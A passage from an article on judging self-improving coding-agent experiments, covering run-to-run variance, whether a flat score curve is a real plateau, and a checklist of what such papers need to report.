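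The repeated runs do help with another comparison. A version of the search in which the original agent wrote all the changes improved early and then levelled off, reaching 28% on Polyglot in one run. If this version's results vary as much as the full system's, that score is almost five standard errors below the full system's average. This is fairly good evidence that having the original agent write every change limited the search, although three runs of the full system give only a rough estimate of the variation. On SWE-bench Verified, this version scored 39% and the full system scored 50%, but without repeated runs there is no estimate of how much of that gap is chance.

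The main curve provides no evidence of a plateau. The best agent descends from one created at iteration 56, so the final flat stretch lasted at most 23 iterations. If the candidates were independent, iterations 58 to 80 would produce no new best score 71% of the time by chance alone. The search was also smaller than it looks, because only 51% of the new versions could still edit code. One run took about two weeks, and under the same assumption another two weeks would have only an even chance of producing a new best score. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would help.

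The test wasn't the limit either. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the solver, the same scaffold scored 59.5% on the 200 tasks.

### What a paper should report

Readers often can't make even these simple calculations. In the nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the number of self-improvement runs was missing from 152 of 178 columns of results. Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing the evaluation noise and the variation between runs. Hu and Tang recommend reporting a held-out score with its standard error next to the selection score.

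For readers to interpret a plateau, a paper needs to report at least:

- the solver, the proposer, and the parts of the scaffold that the loop could change
- the number of independent runs and the result of each one
- the number of selection tasks, the attempts per task, the acceptance rule, and whether the loop re-scored its incumbent
- the number of candidates tried, valid and accepted, with every candidate's score as well as the best so far
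- the total cost, including failed candidates and the proposer's calls
- repeated scores of one unchanged version
- held-out scores for the starting version, the version at the start of the flat stretch and the final version, with the standard errors of the differences
- the highest valid score on the test, and how the researchers checked the tasks and the scorer
- the margin, the larger budget they tried, and the upper limit on the gain it brought
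- the version they finally chose, and why

Most of this is already in the logs of a finished run, but the repeated scores, the held-out scores and the test with a larger budget need new evaluations. The last usually takes by far the most compute. A paper that leaves out that test can report that its curve went flat, but it can't claim a genuine plateau.

Scoring each result many times can also reduce the number of runs needed to compare methods. Zeng and colleagues estimate that on Terminal-Bench it would cut the number from 23 runs per method to about 3.
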